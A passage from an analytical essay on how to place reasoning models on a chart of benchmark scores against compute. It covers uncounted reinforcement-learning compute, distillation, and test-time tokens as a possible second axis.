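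The total excludes compute for the early R1's reinforcement learning because the amount is unconfirmed. Including everything else raises R1's training compute by a factor of 1.7, but R1 would still need about 90 times as much compute to lie on the curve. Uncounted compute therefore doesn't explain most of the gap between R1 and the older models.

Adding the compute from each stage also assumes that every operation improves the model equally. In an example from Ord, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, a rise of 9%. By his estimates, this improves the model about as much as doubling pre-training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, as xAI's launch chart suggested for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 for the same benefit. Total compute would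 therefore understate the improvement from early increases in reinforcement learning and overstate it for later ones.

Distillation also makes it unclear how much compute to assign to each model. If one large model teaches ten small ones, adding its full training compute to each student's total counts that compute ten times, while dividing it by ten makes each student's position on the axis depend on how many other students there are. Experiments and abandoned runs raise a similar problem. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's development probably used more compute overall than GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5's final run used less, so the order of the two models depends on which compute is counted.

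The remaining option is a second axis for test-time compute. Adding it to training compute on the existing axis would make no visible difference, because it is so much smaller. Generating an answer takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) refines this rule to include the extra compute that long texts require. A model with R1's 37 billion active parameters that writes 8,000 tokens per question would use about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on all 198 questions, about one part in 33 million of R1's training compute.

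With two axes, each human level becomes a curve across the chart instead of a single crossing point. Ruiloba Portilla estimates two points on such a curve for a score of 70%, almost exactly the recruited-expert level. Models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens to reach it, and models trained with around 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more test-time compute for one order less training compute, but his token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders. Ord cites two earlier estimates of about 1.5 orders.

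A small model can't reach every score just by reasoning longer. Prucs and colleagues tested 19 open models and found that accuracy stops improving once the chain of thought is long enough, though this happens later on GPQA than on easier tests. Almost all the models also used more computation on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right.

A second axis requires more data than the first. Ruiloba Portilla had to average the ten best runs in each band of token counts, which mixes models from different dates and developers, and a token takes far more compute in a large model than in a small one. The number of tokens needed for a given score also changes over time. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Epoch AI found that reaching about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and only 5 million in December. The people whose scores set the human lines also spent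 different amounts of time thinking, and there is no agreed way to convert their minutes into FLOP.

The best compromise for measuring the distance between the human levels is to leave out reasoning models and fit one slope with a separate intercept for each period. This keeps the focus on pre-training compute but leaves a wide margin of error near the expert level. A chart meant to show how models reached that level needs to include reasoning models, and it should show the number of tokens beside each point even when there aren't enough data for a full second axis.
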